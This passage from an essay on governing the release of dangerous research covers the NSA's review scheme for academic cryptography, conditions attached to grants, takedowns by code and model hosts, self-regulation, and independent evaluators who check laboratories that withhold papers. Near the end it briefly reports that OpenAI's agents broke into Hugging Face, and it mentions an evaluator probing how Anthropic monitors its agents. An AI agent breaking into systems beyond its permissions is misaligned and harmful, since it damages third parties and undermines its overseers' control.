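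One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on his encryption device, threatening him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, but withdrew the order after protests. Davida argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge with practical use against real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

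#### Who complied

Accounts of the scheme disagree. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, and everyone accepted the solution in both cases. In 1984 Pierce repeated another writer's verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the scheme was still in effect in the 1990s, the NSA had requested few changes, and academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. Inman recalled that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart".

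Wallerstein estimated that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year. Even if the scheme had run for two full years by 1982, 46 papers would be more than a fifth of the total, so researchers can't have ignored it completely. Even before the scheme, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) routinely sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to colleagues for comment. The later accounts may both be right if the procedure officially remained in place after most authors had stopped using it.

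The best-known failure involved Merkle, who by 1989 worked at Xerox. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish his paper on new ciphers, and Xerox held it back. One of the colleagues reviewing the paper then gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Gilmore wrote that the bureaucracy in the way had "no *legal* power to restrict us". This fits Bostrom's unilateralist's curse, in which one person willing to release a result is enough for it to get out, and here that person had not written the paper.

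Accounts of Xerox's motive also differed. In a press report that August, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, Gilmore said officials close to the company had told him it feared for its business with the NSA. A Xerox vice president said the delay was "a question of a business decision" and had nothing to do with pressure from the NSA. Both explanations are commercial, although the NSA objected on national security grounds.

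#### Was the NSA right to worry?

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the scheme collapsed because so many people had found uses for cryptography. He also said the damage had been smaller than he expected, since few buyers outside governments wanted strong encryption at first. In hindsight, he said, he would have asked how quickly the new methods could protect companies as well as the state.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the NSA focused on how publication would help its adversaries and gave too little weight to how it would help defenders. It had reason to, because part of its job was reading other countries' messages. A different agency might have judged the same papers differently.

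The scheme would also be hard to copy. Cryptography then had a few dozen active researchers, most of whom worked together, and an agency that understood their papers. Machine learning is a much larger field, and voice cloning, drug design and automated hacking would each need different experts. Even the NSA worried that it might miss a "blockbuster" paper as cryptography grew.

Older examples suggest that a narrow request works better than a broad one. Pierce recounts that an American scheme for voluntary press censorship failed in the First World War because other publications printed what the participants left out. A 1954 scheme that asked businesses not to send unclassified strategic data abroad was largely ineffective. But journalists generally complied in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship gave them a short code naming specific kinds of military information. They may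 have been more willing to comply because of the war, but they also knew exactly what the government wanted them to leave out.

### What a grant can require

After these conflicts, the NSA paid more attention to research funding. It had already begun reading cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research. The NSF agreed to this in 1977 but said it would not accept unexplained objections.

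The basic weakness of reviewing proposals is that nobody has the results yet. The NSA approved a grant to Ronald Rivest at MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, an encryption method that later protected most encrypted internet traffic. According to an internal history, the proposal was so general "that the Agency did not spot the threat", but Rivest could hardly have warned the NSA about a method he had not yet invented.

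In December 1980 the NSF gave a grant to Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, with a condition on his results. He had to report any that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for the NSF to review them before publication. MIT found the wording incompatible with its own policy on cryptography and negotiated different terms before Rivest received his next grant in September 1981.

A funder of AI research could adapt that clause. It might ask the voice-cloning group to report any model that can copy a stranger's voice from a few seconds of speech, and to wait up to 60 days while an adviser talks to banks and telephone companies. The deadline would protect the group from an indefinite review. But the funder would have to find the adviser. The NSF faced a similar problem, and had to pass questions about secrecy to other agencies because it had no power to classify anything.

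Stanford has tested a different condition, requiring applicants to a university AI funding programme to complete an Ethics and Society Review before receiving any money. Applicants described the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them, then discussed the statement with a panel from several disciplines. In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and often raised concerns about dual use, harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

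Those answers are encouraging, since most researchers who wrote NeurIPS impact statements had seen them as a burden. But the answers are self-reported, and they concern design more than release. A panel might persuade the voice-cloning group to add a watermark at the start, when it is still easy. The panel could not know then how short a recording the finished model would need, so it would have to meet the group again before the upload.

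Funders also want people to use the research they pay for, which is why the Wellcome Trust gave biologists conflicting instructions. A funder that measures success by downloads would give the voice-cloning group a reason to publish. None of these conditions apply to a company that pays for its own research, or to a student with a borrowed graphics card.

### Servers, code hosts and professional bodies

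Every public release has to be hosted somewhere, so the sites that host papers and code could in principle check them all. In practice, they check for different things. Volunteers at arXiv check whether a submission is scholarly and in the right category. The biology server bioRxiv also screens papers for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk.

A preprint server that checks papers only for relevance will post a clear account of how to clone a voice. Authors can later mark a paper on arXiv as withdrawn, but earlier versions stay available. That rule is good for the scientific record, but it means the group should treat the decision to post as final.

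Code hosts remove things more often. In March 2021 GitHub took down a researcher's working demonstration of an attack on the email system Microsoft Exchange, which criminals were already attacking. Security researchers objected, noting that Microsoft owned GitHub and asking whether GitHub would have done the same to protect another company's customers. GitHub rewrote its policy that year to explicitly allow security research that could also cause harm, but it may still restrict material that supports attacks already under way.

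In 2022 the model host Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive forum. Such removals mostly come too late to recall copies that other people have made, but they may still help by making a model harder for the least skilled people to find.

The maker of a dataset can also withdraw it. The Partnership on AI recounts that MIT apologised in 2020 and took down a large collection of labelled images that contained derogatory slurs. In each of these cases, somebody acted after a public complaint or an attack, so removal is a poor defence against a model that fraudsters use quietly.

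Professional bodies have broader principles and less access to researchers. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, tells members in its code of ethics to avoid harm, and can expel those who break the code. But researchers can post preprints without being members, and "avoid harm" is no more help to the voice-cloning group with the upload than NeurIPS's code is.

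Researchers can also put pressure on one another without any formal body. In June 2020 a university press release said that Springer would publish a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A large group of researchers signed an open letter against the paper, and Springer said it had only been considering it and had rejected it. Public criticism can reach anyone, but it depends on critics hearing about the work in time. It also falls more heavily on visible papers than on dangerous ones, and the press release had made this one unusually visible.

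### Self-government or an outside authority?

Researchers who want to govern themselves can cite the NSA's dealings with academic cryptographers. Under Inman, the agency saw academic cryptography mainly as a danger, while the academics correctly foresaw that businesses would need it. They also understood their work better than most officials could. Compulsory rules would probably have made them less willing to cooperate, as the study group expected, and could have kept useful methods from people who needed protection.

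But researchers have interests too. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that during the dispute he had stopped asking what was right and listened to his ego, because he stood to gain so much influence from the fight. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, said that anyone with a breakthrough wants people to hear about it: "You're an interested party." A laboratory with investors has further reasons to decide in its own favour.

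Self-government also leaves the defector problem unsolved, because groups can refuse to join. A law can reduce the problem within one country by applying the same rule to everybody. In biosafety, as Ovadya and Whittlestone noted, local government usually carries out audits, often without warning, so inspectors don't have to rely on a laboratory to report its own lapses.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has suggested a self-regulatory body for the industry. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* collects several objections. One critic asked whether a company could escape oversight by never releasing its model and using it only to build stronger ones. Connor Leahy, who once kept his own copy of GPT-2 private after talking to OpenAI, opposed giving the industry regulatory power and wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence.

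The stronger argument is for leaving most publication decisions to researchers and their institutions, and using law for a short list of results that specialists agree are dangerous. A recipe for a pandemic virus clearly belongs on that list, but the voice-cloning paper might not, since people disagree about its risks and many patients would benefit. Pierce argued that even a limited system of review before publication would need court oversight to be constitutional, which would also make officials defend their reasons to someone outside their agency.

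Courts can't always keep information secret. A judge ordered *The Progressive* not to publish its article on the hydrogen bomb, but according to the National Research Council, the order ended after a newspaper printed similar information.

### Who would check needless withholding?

All the enforcers in the table are better able to notice a careless release than unnecessary withholding. People harmed by a released model can complain. When a laboratory withholds a harmless paper, the people who would have used it don't know what they have missed. An authority that licenses releases would not see the paper either, because nobody would apply for a licence.

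The cryptographers' appeals committee offered some protection, since the NSA chose only two of its five members. Navaie's procedure would also let people appeal against a restriction. But an author whose employer ordered the paper withheld may not dare to appeal, and other scientists can't appeal unless they know the paper exists.

Charnock and colleagues describe "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators work in a company's offices with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran the first one at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how the company monitors its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to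 host more of these assessments.

These assessments concern how companies use and control AI internally, not which papers they publish. But Charnock and colleagues address a small version of the same problem, because a company may want to cut sensitive passages from an evaluator's report. They propose giving the company a narrow right to make such cuts and leaving the evaluator in control of the rest. The evaluator would make sure the company did not remove findings just because they were unfavourable, and would tell readers if a cut affected the conclusions.

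A laboratory could give an evaluator the same role for its unpublished research. The laboratory would list every paper it withheld for safety, with the reason, and the evaluator would read a random sample. Suppose the list had 100 papers and safety was only a pretext for 20 of them. An evaluator who read 15 would have about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 20. The evaluator could then publish the share of weak reasons without revealing any paper's contents.

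The evaluator would still need to know both the science and the threat to recognise a pretext. The laboratory could also avoid the check by labelling a paper "strategic" instead of "dangerous", as DeepMind reportedly does with its embargo, but it could then no longer present a commercial decision as a sacrifice for public safety.
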